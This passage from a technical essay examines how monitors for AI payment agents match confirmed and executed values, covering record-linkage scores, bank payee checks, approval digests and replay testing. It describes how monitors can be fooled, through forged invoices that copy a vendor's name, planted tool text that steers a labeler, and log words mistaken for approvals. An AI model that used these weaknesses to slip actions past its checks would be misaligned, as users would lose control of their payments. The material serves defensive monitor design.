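As with Alice's account, the monitor can then look up which cluster the alias pointed to on the dates of the confirmation and the call, and ask for confirmation again if the clusters differ. A retired alias should stay unassigned while any confirmation that uses it is still valid, so that a late call causes an error instead of reaching a new target.

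The alias table, like the rest of the canonicalizer, needs a version number in the log. Fatmi's sample decision record contains the policy version and a hash of the system's state, but no separate field for the alias table. Unless the table is part of the policy or the state, an auditor can't tell which version produced a canonical form.

### Scoring two records

Sometimes the records share no identifier and the table has no entry. The standard method for this case, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, compares the records field by field and adds up the evidence.

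Each field needs two probabilities, m and u. The field agrees with probability m if the records belong to the same party (a true pair) and with probability u if they belong to different parties (a false pair). A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the total, and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

Suppose the user confirmed a payment to Nordwind GmbH in Hamburg, and the agent has an invoice from Nordwind GmbH in Kiel. Names agree in 95% of true pairs and 1% of false pairs, and cities agree in 90% of true pairs and 5% of false pairs:

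```
name agrees:     log₂(0.95 / 0.01) =  6.57
city disagrees:  log₂(0.10 / 0.95) = −3.25
total:                                3.32
```

With thresholds of 0 and 6, the software accepts a pair whose total is above 6, rejects one whose total is below 0, and sends anything in between to a person. This pair goes to review, which seems right, because the company may have moved, may have two offices, or may be a different company.

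A total of 3.32 means that this combination is ten times as common among true pairs as among false ones (2 to the power of 3.32 is about 10). The other combinations are:

| Name | City | Total | Share of true pairs | Share of false pairs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 10.74 | 85.5% | 0.05% | accept |
| agrees | disagrees | 3.32 | 9.5% | 0.95% | review |
| disagrees | agrees | −0.14 | 4.5% | 4.95% | reject |
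| disagrees | disagrees | −7.56 | 0.5% | 94.05% | reject |

Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule based on the same comparisons, with the same rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, sends fewer pairs to review than theirs. The proof assumes that the probabilities are correct.

A false-match rate of 0.05% applies to each comparison, so the expected number of false matches grows with the vendor list. If the software compares an invoice with 1,000 vendors, one of them correct, the correct record agrees on name and city with probability 0.855. On average, about 0.5 of the 999 wrong records also agree, so 37% of all the pairs the software accepts would be false. A longer vendor list needs a higher threshold or more fields.

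Comparing more fields helps only if they provide new evidence. Adding the weights assumes that the fields agree independently of one another, both among true pairs and among false pairs. Nordwind GmbH and Nordwind AG may belong to one group and share an office, a web domain and a telephone exchange. Each match raises the total, although all three result from belonging to the same group.

A worse problem for payments is that the probabilities come from honest records. Two unrelated companies rarely have the same name, so u is 0.01. An attacker copies the name on purpose, which brings u close to 1 and lowers the true weight of an agreeing name from 6.57 to log₂(0.95/1), or −0.07. The software still uses 6.57, so a forged invoice with the right name and city scores 10.74, the highest total in the table.

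For this reason, a rule should never permit a payment based on a score alone. The score can be used to suggest a vendor record, and the user then confirms the account in that record. Rules that block calls can use scores more freely, with the lower threshold as the loose relation in the two-relation method.

Even in rules that block, matching names in every transaction can produce many false matches. Banks have to stop payments to people and companies under EU sanctions, and many did so by screening the payer and payee of each transfer. According to the European Union's regulation, this flagged a very high number of transfers, the large majority of which involved nobody on the sanctions lists. Banks had no time to investigate flagged instant transfers, so they rejected them. For instant transfers, the regulation now requires each bank to check its own customers at least once a day instead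 of screening each transaction.

Companies that run agents can copy this arrangement. When a user blocks a name, the software searches the vendor list once, a person settles the doubtful cases, and the block stores the identifiers of the matching vendors. From then on the monitor compares identifiers. Vendors added later still need a name check, but it can run when someone adds them, with no payment waiting.

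### How chained matches merge two companies

Software that cleans up a vendor list usually has to put the records into groups, one for each company. A common way is to link every accepted pair and treat all records connected by links as one company. Three records are enough to show what can happen:

| Record | Name | City |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nordwind GmbH | Hamburg |
| B | Nordwind | (missing) |
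| C | Nordwind AG | Munich |

Suppose the software counts a short name as agreeing with any longer version of it and gives a missing field a weight of 0. A and B then score 6.57, above the upper threshold, and so do B and C. The software links both pairs, which puts A and C in one group. But A and C disagree on name and city, and they score −7.56, the lowest possible total, when compared directly.

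If a confirmation covers the whole group, the user's approval of Nordwind GmbH also permits a payment to Nordwind AG. The groups can merge long after the confirmation. Records A and C may be in separate groups for years until somebody enters record B without a city, and then every old confirmation for either company covers both.

The software can prevent this by requiring every pair in a group to match. Record B then can't link A and C, and because it matches both equally well, a person has to decide which one it belongs with. As with tolerances for amounts, the monitor should also compare each payee with the record the user confirmed, not with other members of its group. In a blocking rule, chains only cause unnecessary blocks.

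### Asking the payee's bank

The bank that holds an account knows who owns it. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to use this knowledge in a service called verification of payee. EBA's *A match made in heaven* (2025), a note by payment practitioners at the Euro Banking Association, describes the steps:

1. The payer enters the payee's name and IBAN.
2. The payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank.
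3. The payee's bank compares the name with its records and returns one of four answers: match, close match, no match, or check not possible.
4. After a close match, the payer's bank shows the name registered for the account. After either of the last two answers, it warns that the money may reach an account that the named payee doesn't hold.
5. The payer authorizes the transfer or cancels it.

An agent's software can use the answers like this:

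| Answer | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| Match | Show the name and IBAN in the confirmation window |
| Close match | Show the registered name beside the name on the invoice, and record that the user saw both |
| No match | Refuse, unless the user has verified the IBAN with the payee by another route |
| Check not possible | Do the same as for no match, but give the reason if the bank supplied one |

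EU law requires the bank to check the payee's name against the IBAN before the payer can authorize the transfer. This order also suits a confirmation rule, because the user sees the bank's answer before confirming the IBAN, and the monitor later compares the IBAN in the call with the confirmed one. That comparison is still necessary because the bank can establish that a name and an account belong together, but it doesn't know which invoice the user wanted to pay. An attacker who founds a company called Nordwind Services GmbH and opens an account for it will get a full match.

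The regulation doesn't specify how similar two names must be, but it gives examples of names that almost match, such as those that differ in accents, in transliteration, or between everyday and official use. According to SEPAmail, banks compare a person's first name and surname, or a company's legal or commercial name. The European Payments Council, which runs the scheme, publishes recommendations on details such as special characters and titles. But each payee's bank sets its own criteria and is responsible for the result, according to the EBA. One bank may therefore accept "ABC Ltd" for "ABC Limited" while another reports a mismatch.

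Counting the edits between two spellings doesn't settle such cases. Turning "ABC Ltd" into "ABC Limited" takes four single-character edits, and so does turning "Nordwind AG" into "Nordwind GmbH". The first pair is almost certainly one company and the second is two, so no limit on the number of edits gets both right. A list of equivalent legal forms would get both right, because Ltd is short for Limited but AG is not short for GmbH.

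By April 2026, 2,768 payment providers had joined the Verification of Payee (VOP) scheme, according to the European Payments Council (EPC, 2026). With so many sets of criteria, a monitor can't predict a bank's answer from the two names, so the software has to record the answer as an event. *Various improvements on VOP* (2025), a list of changes from the payment software vendor Numeral, shows what else is worth recording: the names the software fetched, the distance measure it used and the thresholds.

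Some mismatches arise even when the payee is correct. The verification service accepts names of up to 140 characters, but ordinary euro transfers allow only 70, so software may cut off a long company name. The EPC has consulted on raising the limit for transfers to 140. Branches may trade under names that the bank doesn't have on file. If one company collects money for others, or gives each customer a virtual IBAN that leads to a main account, the bank may check only the main account holder's name. The EBA advises companies to print on their invoices the exact name payers should enter, which would also help an agent that copies the name from an invoice.

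Mismatches were frequent at first. *Verification of Payee* (2025), a report by Luxembourg's bankers' association, ABBL, cites early feedback from the country showing 60% matches, 19% close matches, 14% no matches and 7% checks that were not possible. At these rates, an agent paying 100 suppliers would have to interrupt its user 40 times. The EBA expects users who see frequent mismatches to start ignoring the warnings.

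The rates have probably improved. LUXHUB, which runs a verification platform, reports that matches and close matches have together made up more than 90% of its answers since December 2025. It attributes this to better customer data from the banks and changes in its matching rules. Better data reduces false mismatches, but looser rules would also raise the figure by accepting wrong names, so a high match rate doesn't show that the answers are right.

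Evidence that the service prevents errors comes mainly from users. In a survey for Latvijas Banka in February 2026, 68% of Latvia's population had noticed the check, and half of those said it or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. The central bank's own service processed 57.4 million requests in its first five months. Neither the survey nor the request count measures how many of the mismatches were real errors.

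The rules let business customers opt out of the check when they submit many payments as a package, so a company's agent that pays in batches may receive no answers. Banks must also tell customers how ignoring a warning affects their right to a refund. If an agent dismisses a warning, its user could lose that right, so only the user should be able to dismiss one.

### Language models as resolvers

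A bank can't help when the user writes "pay the supplier from Hamburg" or "book the Chicago trip". A language model can often identify what such a phrase refers to. MENTOR turns text into events with a language model that Anand and colleagues call the labeler.

The labeler has two tasks. Before the agent's first tool call, it turns the user's request into one or more events with fixed fields, for example:

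```
request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false)
```

When a tool returns free text, the labeler picks one label from a short list, or none. For a distance check, the label can be "500 km or more". MENTOR's rules use these labels like any other values, so the model supplies the values and ordinary code compares them.

A labeling error can change the verdict in either direction, and it can even steer the agent:

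| Labeler's error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Writes urgent=true, although the user gave no urgent reason | The agent may book business class against company policy |
| Writes urgent=false, although the user gave one | MENTOR blocks a permitted booking |
| Labels a distance of 450 km as "500 km or more" | The ban on short flights doesn't apply |
| Writes Montreal instead of Chicago | MENTOR reminds the agent to book a trip to Montreal |

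The last error is possible because MENTOR tracks what the agent still has to do and suggests suitable calls. In a payment system, a model that reads "the Hamburg invoice, not the Munich one" and records a confirmation for the Munich company would create the same kind of gap.

Anand and colleagues did not measure how many labels were correct. They changed the labeler and measured how often the agent passed a task three times in a row. These are the results for one agent, based on the open model Qwen3, in a set of tasks about treating patients and another about customer service for a shop:

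| Labeler | Patients | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 68% | 44% |
| Qwen3, without this training | 5% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2% | 44% |

In the shop tasks, the labeler made no clear difference, since the standard errors are 6 or 7 percentage points. In the patient tasks, the results depended almost entirely on the labeler. Without MENTOR, the same agent passed five runs in a row on 33% of the patient tasks, which is a harder test than three in a row. MENTOR with a weak labeler therefore did much worse than no monitor, probably because it enforced the rules on wrong or missing events.

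To build training data for the small labeler, Anand and colleagues had 160 real examples reworded three times each and asked GPT-4.1 to label the new versions. They kept the 441 of 480 rewordings (92%) that got the same label as before. Some of the other 39 may have changed the meaning, so they can't all be counted as errors. Still, a user who phrases a confirmation differently may occasionally get a different event label.

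MENTOR's short lists of labels limit what planted text can do. An attacker who controls a tool's output might trick the labeler into choosing the wrong label, but can't make it add a new destination, because the destination comes from the user's request. However, the design has a drawback for confirmation rules. Anand and colleagues note that MENTOR doesn't suit tasks in which the agent has to talk with people, and most confirmations happen in conversation.

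A developer can apply the same restriction to payees. The software gives the model the vendor list and accepts only a record number from that list, or "none". It then shows the user the name and account in the chosen record, and stores the record number with the confirmation. The model shouldn't run again when the payment call arrives, because it may choose a different record for the same words.

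## Executing the stored value instead of comparing a new one

Storing a record number with the confirmation means no model has to interpret the user's words twice. Software can also store the complete payment the user confirmed and later execute that copy. The agent then refers to the stored payment without writing the payee or amount again, so the monitor has no second spelling to compare.

### Confirming a draft and then sending it

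Suppose the agent creates a payment draft with Nordwind GmbH's account number and 1500 euros. The software stores it as d-381 and shows its contents to the user, who confirms. The agent then calls `pay_draft("d-381")` with no other arguments. The confirmation rule becomes:

```
□ ∀d. ( pay_draft(d) → ⊖ ( ¬( edited(d) ∨ pay_draft(d) ) S confirmed(d) ) )
```

The agent may pay draft d if the user confirmed it and nobody has edited or paid it since. Without the condition on edits, the agent could change the payee after the confirmation and still pay the draft.

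This rule compares only draft identifiers. Literal equality is the right test for them because the software issues each identifier once and in one spelling. If the agent writes d-318 by mistake, the software looks up draft 318, and the rule allows the payment only if the user confirmed that draft too.

The draft should contain an account number rather than a name like "Alice", which could refer to a different account by the time of the payment.

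Many agent frameworks similarly pause a run at a tool call and resume it after approval. Kodathala and colleagues tested whether the approved arguments were the ones executed. The OpenAI Agents SDK ties each call identifier to one set of arguments and rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ. LangGraph and Agno execute whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could measure, three kept the arguments fixed, one did so partly and four did not. In five, restoring an earlier saved state allowed a used approval to work again. The list of used drafts should therefore be stored outside the run's own state.

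### Referring to an earlier tool result

An agent can also fill a single field by reference. Suppose it looks up Nordwind GmbH in the vendor records, and the software stores the result as r-12. The payment call can then name the result instead of copying the account number:

```
{"name": "pay", "arguments": {
  "payee":  {"result": "r-12", "field": "account"},
  "amount": {"result": "r-15", "field": "total"}}}
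```

The software inserts the stored values before the tool runs. If r and s are the two references, the rule is:

```
□ ∀r ∀s. ( pay_ref(r, s) → ♦ confirmed_ref(r, s) )
```

The confirmation window has to show the values behind the references, and stored results must never change. A false mismatch is still possible if the agent looks up the vendor again and gets a new reference, r-19, for the same account. Comparing the inserted account numbers fixes this, and is easy because both come from the same database in the same notation.

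A reference copies a value exactly, even if the value is untrustworthy, such as an account number from a forged invoice. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore restricts where each value may go. In one example, an agent reads an error log that an attacker could have written. Trusted code can extract a file path from the log, validate it and release it for the call's `file_path` field only, so the path can't determine which tool runs. The word "approved" in the log can't fill the approval field, which requires trusted approval state or a validated reference to an approval.

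Before a call runs, a gate converts it into a canonical form called the action manifest. The gate checks the source of every protected field, the effect of any code or commands in the call, and whether the agent may make the call at all. It then uses up a single-use permission and executes the call. The gate still compares some values, because a field's value must match the digest of an authorized value or satisfy a narrow condition such as a permitted range.

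In a test of 400 coding episodes, 231 ended with the task safely completed, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized field, effect or call. The system assumes its approval records are correct, so it doesn't establish that the user saw the right payee.

### Approving a digest of the whole call

An approval can also cover every argument at once. The software turns the call into a fixed sequence of bytes and computes a digest h, for example with the hash function SHA-256. The rule then has a single variable:

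```
□ ∀h. ( execute(h) → ♦ approved(h) )
```

Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so equal digests mean equal bytes. The difficulty is to produce the same bytes for the same call, since JSON allows many spellings of one object. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, define one output for each:

- Spaces between the parts of the object disappear.
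- Fields appear in a fixed order, which depends on the numerical codes of the characters in their names. This also applies to objects inside objects, but lists keep their order.
- Numbers appear as JavaScript would print them, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002.
- Text keeps its characters. The scheme replaces an escape code such as `\u20ac` with the character it stands for, €, but it doesn't apply Unicode normalization.

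For example, `{"payee": "Nordwind GmbH", "amount": 1.50e3}` becomes `{"amount":1500,"payee":"Nordwind GmbH"}`. The scheme fixes the bytes, but it contains no information about what a field means to the tool:

| Pair | Same bytes? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| The same fields in a different order | yes | yes |
| 1500 and 1.50e3 | yes | yes |
| 1500 and "1500" | no | yes, if the tool accepts both |
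| "é" as one character, and as "e" plus an accent | no | usually |
| The same two email recipients in a different order | no | yes |
| Customer numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993, written as JSON numbers | yes | no |

In the last row, the usual binary number format can't store the second number, so the parser rounds it to the first, creating a false match before canonicalization. Rundgren and colleagues require text for numbers this format can't store, and expect applications to use text for money too. The software must then leave the text unchanged until it has computed the digest. A parser that turns "055" into an integer and writes it back as "55" changes the digest.

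The software therefore has to normalize the values before it applies RFC 8785. In *JCS Canonicalisation Discipline for Agentic-Payment Receipts*, Hopley (2026) notes that the same moment produces three different digests when it is written as 12:00 with a "Z" for universal time, as 12:00 with the offset +00:00, and as 13:00 with +01:00. Hopley therefore requires a whole number of milliseconds instead. Hopley also recommends writing amounts as text in minor units, whereas the Agent Payments Protocol requires integers. The digests for €1,500 therefore differ, because Hopley's convention gives the string "150000" and the protocol gives the integer 150000.

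Programs that follow the scheme produce the same bytes. Hopley reports a test of eight implementations, each in a different programming language, on 24 sample objects, and every result matched the expected bytes.

A program that departs from the scheme can lose this agreement. The open-source Agent Governance Toolkit (Microsoft, 2026) enforces policies on agents' actions, and its approvals cover a digest of the whole action. But it writes floating-point numbers as Python does, so the float 1500 becomes `1500.0`, while RFC 8785 requires `1500`. Kodathala and colleagues tried five sample floats and found that, for three of them, a verifier in another programming language would compute a different digest. The verifier would then reject a valid approval, which would block the action needlessly but wouldn't create a security gap. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping floats out of calls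 that need approval.

### How Agent Step-Up executes an approved call

Kodathala and colleagues built their approval gateway, Agent Step-Up, around such a digest. For a call that needs approval, it works like this:

1. The agent sends the tool call to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine. It can add an explanation.
2. The gateway normalizes the arguments and builds a descriptor. This lists the tool, the kind of effect (such as "pay"), every argument with its type, all recipients, the user, the session, and the times of issue and expiry. It leaves out the explanation.
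3. The gateway applies RFC 8785 to the descriptor and computes its SHA-256 digest.
4. It stores the descriptor and gives the agent nothing but an approval identifier.
5. The user opens the gateway's page on a phone and sees a card built from the descriptor. The agent's explanation is folded away and marked as untrusted.
6. If the user approves, a passkey on the phone signs the digest together with the approval identifier. A passkey is a private key that the phone uses only after checking that the user is present.
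7. The agent calls again with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used in one indivisible step and executes the stored descriptor.

The agent doesn't need to send the arguments again. If it does and their digest differs, the gateway refuses the call.

The card shows the values that the gateway will use, so the user can see normalization errors. For example, when the gateway changes Smith@old.example to smith@old.example, a different mailbox, the card shows the changed address. A monitor that lowercased addresses only for its comparison would hide the difference.

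Descriptors with different digests must also produce different cards. For example, the card puts text in quotation marks so that the value true and the word "true" look different. Kodathala and colleagues checked this requirement with automated tests.

### What the proofs establish

Kodathala and colleagues modelled the gateway in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds counterexamples. The model covers any number of sessions and lets the agent choose every call and send the gateway any message. The proofs rest on three assumptions:

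- **Card:** The user decides from the trusted fields of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- **Registration:** Only the owner of the phone can register the user's first passkey.
- **Page:** The approval page shows the card that belongs to the digest it asks the phone to sign. The phone doesn't display what it signs, so the user can't check this.

These are the main results:

| Guarantee | Assumptions |
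|---|---|
| If the gateway executes an action under an approval, the user approved that action beforehand | card, registration, page |
| Each approval leads to at most one execution | none |
| If someone who has only the user's public key accepts an approval as genuine, the user's phone signed exactly that digest | registration |
| Under a standing permission for similar calls, the recipient is the approved one and the amount is no higher than approved | card, registration, page |

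Whenever Kodathala and colleagues removed one of the assumptions, Tamarin found a run that broke a guarantee. The model doesn't cover text that a standing permission leaves open. As with *LEANGUARD*, the proofs don't cover whether the software read the agent's call correctly.

The assumption about the card concerns human behaviour, but Kodathala and colleagues did not test it on people. A simulated approver that accepted the agent's explanation let through 54% of harmful requests, whether it saw the card or only the agent's description. Across 15 real language models acting as approvers, the share of harmful requests refused rose from 30% with the agent's description to 98% with the card. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

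The phone itself made no measurable difference compared with a trusted window on the agent's own machine. But in the tests, an attacker never controlled that machine's display, which is the threat the phone is meant to address.

### Dynamic linking in European payment law

European banks have used a similar idea, called dynamic linking, for years. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires them to tell the payer the amount and the payee, and to make the authentication code specific to both. The bank may accept the code only for that original amount and payee, whereas a plain one-time code would work for any payment the payer's software submitted.

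The law doesn't require a particular technology. The Official Journal of the European Union (2018) lists one-time passwords and digital signatures among the possible solutions. The article also doesn't specify how much of the payee's identifier the code must cover. In the European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, someone asks whether a "meaningful part" is enough. If a code covered only the last four digits of an IBAN, every account whose IBAN ends in those digits would match.

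The European Banking Authority explains that the authentication code for a batch of payments must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. This is weaker than a digest of the whole batch. Suppose the payer approves €100 for Alice and €900 for Nordwind GmbH. Swapping the amounts would change the digest but not the total or the list of payees.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, applies the same principle to purchases by agents. When the user is present, the merchant signs a description of the checkout. A "Trusted Surface" then shows the user the purchase and obtains a signature on two documents, a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* prohibits the Trusted Surface from using a language model.

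Both mandates contain a hash of the signed checkout, and the merchant compares it with the hash of the checkout it sent. AP2 hashes the merchant's signed text exactly as it arrived, so this comparison doesn't need a canonicalizer.

The Payment Mandate also states the payee and the amount. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a sample checkout has a total of 199.0 dollars, while the matching Payment Mandate has 19900, in minor units. The hash identifies the checkout that the payment belongs to, but a program that also checks whether the amounts agree must first convert one of them.

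AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives a payee an identifier, a name and optionally a website. Kodathala and colleagues found that the reference software compares the identifiers, so a different display name can't redirect a payment. But the sample card for the user shows only the name, which the merchant chooses. Two merchants called "Nordwind" would look the same on the card, as Alice's two accounts did, and the signature would protect an identifier the user never saw. Showing the merchant's website or a verified legal name beside the display name would help users tell them apart.

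More comparisons become necessary again when the user is absent, because the user signs limits in advance, such as a list of permitted payees and a range of amounts, and the agent signs the final purchase. AP2 requires the payee to be "present in the allowed array" but doesn't specify which fields must agree, and its own example list omits the required identifier. Comparing complete entries would reject a permitted merchant whenever only one entry included the website, while comparing names would accept the wrong Nordwind.

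The amount range example has a similar flaw. Its maximum is written as 100.50 US dollars, although the specification requires amounts in whole cents. A program that followed the specification would either reject this value or read it as just over one dollar.

### Where a match relation is still necessary

Executing a stored call solves the problem for one confirmation and the action it permits. It does little for a blocking rule. If the user has blocked Polar Tools, every payment to that company is forbidden, whatever its amount or date, and each has a different digest. The monitor has to read the payee p in draft d and compare it with the blocked names:

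```
□ ∀d ∀p. ( ( pay_draft(d) ∧ payee(d, p) )
           → ¬ ♦ ∃q. ( blocked(q) ∧ loose(p, q) ) )
```

The stored draft still helps because the monitor checks the same value that the tool will use. The monitor can also run this check before asking the user to confirm, so the user doesn't have to review a payment that the rule forbids.

Rules that span several sessions need a comparison too. Suppose a company wants to pay each invoice only once. On Monday the agent pays draft d-381, and on Thursday another session creates d-402 for the same invoice. The monitor can't match the drafts by identifier or by Agent Step-Up's digests, which would differ because the descriptor includes the session and the time. It has to compare the supplier and the invoice number, which one system may write as "2026-0417" and another as "2026/417".

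To apply a budget across sessions, the software must match payments to the right budget and decide which ones count. AP2 adds up the purchases approved under a mandate. *ActWithin* (2026), which analyses batches of delegated payments, counts successful settlements instead, and notes that combining the two methods needs an explicit mapping. If a €60 payment fails and the agent retries it successfully, AP2's method could count €120 and *ActWithin*'s €60.

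Users also confirm things in their own words. If the window shows draft d-381 and the user replies "yes, but pay it on Friday", the reply doesn't confirm the stored draft. The software should create a new draft with Friday's date and ask the user to confirm it with a button. If an instruction comes before any draft exists, such as "pay Nordwind's invoice when it arrives", the software can treat it as a request and ask for confirmation once the draft is ready. If the user won't be available then, the software has to turn the instruction into a payee and an upper limit while the user can still check them, and later compare the invoice with both.

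## Testing the comparison before and after deployment

Even with stored drafts, the monitor has to compare payees for blocking rules and invoice numbers across sessions, and a developer should know how often those comparisons are wrong. The easiest tests need only the canonicalizer. Later tests need labelled pairs, access to the tool and recorded runs, but they give a better estimate of how many payments the monitor would wrongly block or allow.

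### Properties that need no expected answers

A program can check on thousands of generated values that a canonicalizer is deterministic and that a second pass changes nothing (idempotence):

```
for each x in samples:
    c(x) on server A  ==  c(x) on server B
    c(c(x))           ==  c(x)
```

The two servers should have different language settings, clocks and time zones, because a test on one machine would miss errors caused by these differences.

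The Greek letter ϔ is worth including as a test value. Saint-Andre (2017), in *Preparation, Enforcement, and Comparison of Internationalized Strings Representing Nicknames*, defines a way to compare display names that changes letters to lower case and then replaces special character variants. Applying both steps once turns ϔ into the capital Ϋ, and applying them again turns that into the small ϋ. In *Re: I-D Action*, a message on the standard's mailing list, a developer of the Go implementation warned that many programmers would probably apply the rules only once, and that new characters could change the number of passes needed.

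The rules also strip spaces at both ends, so a name made only of spaces becomes empty. Saint-Andre requires a check for empty names after the last step. The property test should include this check too, because two names that both become empty would match.

Generated samples can contain values that no developer thought of. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, sent the same tool calls through four checkpoints that apply one policy at different places around an agent. On 186 hand-written cases, the checkpoints agreed wherever Shaw could compare them. Shaw then generated 1,360 more cases, with values such as negative zero, numbers written as text, accents stored as separate characters, and full-width letters. Five of these, all with very large integers, exposed a defect in one checkpoint, which couldn't write the number in canonical form and so never requested a policy decision.

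### Pairs with a known answer

A function that maps every value to the same word passes the determinism and idempotence tests, so the developer also needs a list of pairs with expected answers. Each pair that must match should have a similar one that must differ:

| Must match | Must differ |
|---|---|
| "5 March 2026" and 2026-03-05 | 2026-03-05 and 2026-05-03 |
| 10 and 10.0 | 10 and 2010 |
| "Nordwind GmbH" with one space and with two | Nordwind GmbH and Nordwind AG |
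| €1,500 and 150000 in cents | €1,500 and €15.00 |

In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) used similar rules to trace where the argument values in recorded tool calls came from. Their program ignores differences in capitalization and spacing, and it matches different formats of the same date, number or truth value. It doesn't match the number 10 to part of 2010 or 10.5.

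The expected answers can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues had two annotators check 100 argument values labelled as wrong in each of two datasets. The annotators agreed on 94% of the values in one dataset and 88% in the other. After discussing the rest, they couldn't confirm 3 labels in the first and 4 in the second.

Running two monitors side by side doesn't replace the list if both use the same canonicalizer. Shaw's system evaluates each call with two policy engines and refuses to decide if they disagree. To see what this would catch, Shaw made 108 small changes, one at a time, to code that both engines share. The engines disagreed in 51 cases. Five other changes altered both engines' answers in the same way, and only a written expectation revealed them. Another 38 passed every test, although some may not have changed behaviour.

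A developer can check a pair list the same way, by breaking the canonicalizer on purpose. For example, if the developer makes it drop legal forms and no pair fails, the list needs another pair.

### Asking the tool

Some pairs of confirmed and executed values can't be judged the same or different without checking the tool itself. Ma and colleagues left the pairs 5.0 and 0.05, and 16 and 1600, out of one of their tests because the tool's description didn't state the unit. The developer can find out which unit the tool uses by calling it.

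The developer creates a record under one spelling in a test copy of the tool, looks it up under the other and compares the record numbers. The canonicalizer makes a false mismatch if both spellings reach one record but have different canonical forms, and a false match if they reach two records but have the same canonical form. The lookup has to be the one the payment tool uses, because a search box that returns the nearest name would make almost any two spellings look the same.

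The developer can also test the canonicalizer on the tool's own data, without preparing any pairs. They run it over the whole vendor list and group the records by canonical form. For 4,000 vendors, one pass covers almost 8 million pairs. Every group with more than one record is either a false match or a duplicate in the vendor list, and a person can decide which.

This works for a vendor database or a file system, but a developer can't create test mailboxes on every mail host. For outside hosts, the pair list has to come from documented rules and real cases.

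### Replaying recorded runs

Replaying recorded runs shows which of a canonicalizer's errors affect real calls. Test pairs alone don't show this, because a canonicalizer can fail pairs that never occur in practice, or pass every pair and still fail on a supplier the company pays every week.

Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* uses this method for access rights. It evaluates the access attempts of the last 90 days under both the current and the proposed policy, and lists the attempts whose result changes. Evaluating them under the current policy matters because the rules may have changed since the attempts were logged, and a comparison with the logged results would mix the effects of those earlier changes with the effects of the proposed one.

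To test a new version of a canonicalizer, the developer replays the raw values under the old and new versions and counts the verdicts that change in each direction. If the new version is looser, meaning that it merges more values and separates none that the old one merged, a confirmation rule without revocations can only change verdicts from "refused" to "allowed". Suppose 40 of 10,000 payments change that way and 3 change the other way. The new version must then also separate some values that the old one merged, and someone should read all 43 cases.

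Counting verdicts alone misses some errors. When Shaw made a checkpoint drop a call's arguments, the answer differed from the correct one in only 120 of 217 cases. The other 97 were detectable only by comparing the recorded request with the original call. The replay should therefore also count changed canonical forms, even where the verdict stays the same, because a later rule may depend on those forms.

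### What Kekatos and colleagues measured

The MonPoly replays by Kekatos and colleagues show how uncertain such counts can be. In the banking tasks with GPT-4o, the rule that flags every transfer without an approval raised an alarm on 11 of 25 harmless runs (44.0%). The payee rule raised an alarm on only 6 (24.0%), but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

With only 25 harmless runs, the 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate are wide, from 26.7% to 62.9% for the first rule and from 11.5% to 43.4% for the second. Repeating the comparison with 22 models gives better evidence. False alarms fell for 20 of them and stayed the same for 2.

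The study also tested how much the results depend on reading the log correctly. On the 54 hand-labelled tool names, the keyword program that sorts tools into classes such as payments and deletions had a precision of 0.90, since 27 of the 30 classes it assigned were correct. Its recall was 0.84, since it found 27 of 32. Kekatos and colleagues then replayed the runs under four mappings from names to classes:

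| Mapping | Successful AgentDojo attacks flagged | Harmless AgentDojo runs flagged | STAC attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword program | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Hand labels where available | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keyword program plus the classes it missed | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Tools with more than one class left out | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

STAC is a collection of multi-step attacks. The hand labels are more accurate than the keywords, but they increase false alarms by half. The generic rules flag any risky action that lacks an approval, so when the program recognizes more risky actions, the rules also flag more legitimate ones. A developer who judged the mapping only by false alarms would have kept the keywords, even though they are less accurate.

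The keyword error with "ack" caused 595 ordinary Slack calls to be treated as approvals, and each one suppressed every later alarm in its run. Correcting the keywords raised detection from 40.3% to 63.9% in the Slack tasks and from 61.6% to 70.1% across AgentDojo.

All these mappings concern tool names. Kekatos and colleagues did not vary how the rule compares payees, so they didn't measure how much a different canonicalizer for argument values would change the results. For example, their payee rule recognizes only account numbers written without spaces, so a known supplier whose number appears in groups of four would count as new. They don't report how often this happened. They found that a history built from untrusted text can cause the rule to give wrong results, and that trusting only answers to the agent's own lookups prevented this in their tests.

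Replaying a confirmation rule also requires logs that contain confirmations. AgentDojo has none, and in STAC only 6 of 483 attacks contain an approval. In τ-bench, 52.5% of runs contain a confirmation before the change, but there are no labelled attacks, so the runs could help measure needless blocks but not how many attacks get through.

Altered copies of recorded runs can supply the missing cases. Kekatos and colleagues changed artificial traces in six ways, such as replacing an identifier or inserting an irrelevant event, and MonPoly gave the expected verdict in all 780 tests. Such tests check the monitor's logic. To check the comparison, a developer can take a permitted payment and respell the payee's name, then replace the payee with a similarly named company. The verdict must stay the same after the respelling and change after the replacement.

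### Errors per 1,000 payments

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payment calls in a month. In 980 of them the payee is the one the user confirmed, and in 20 it is someone else. With invented but plausible numbers, three comparisons might perform like this:

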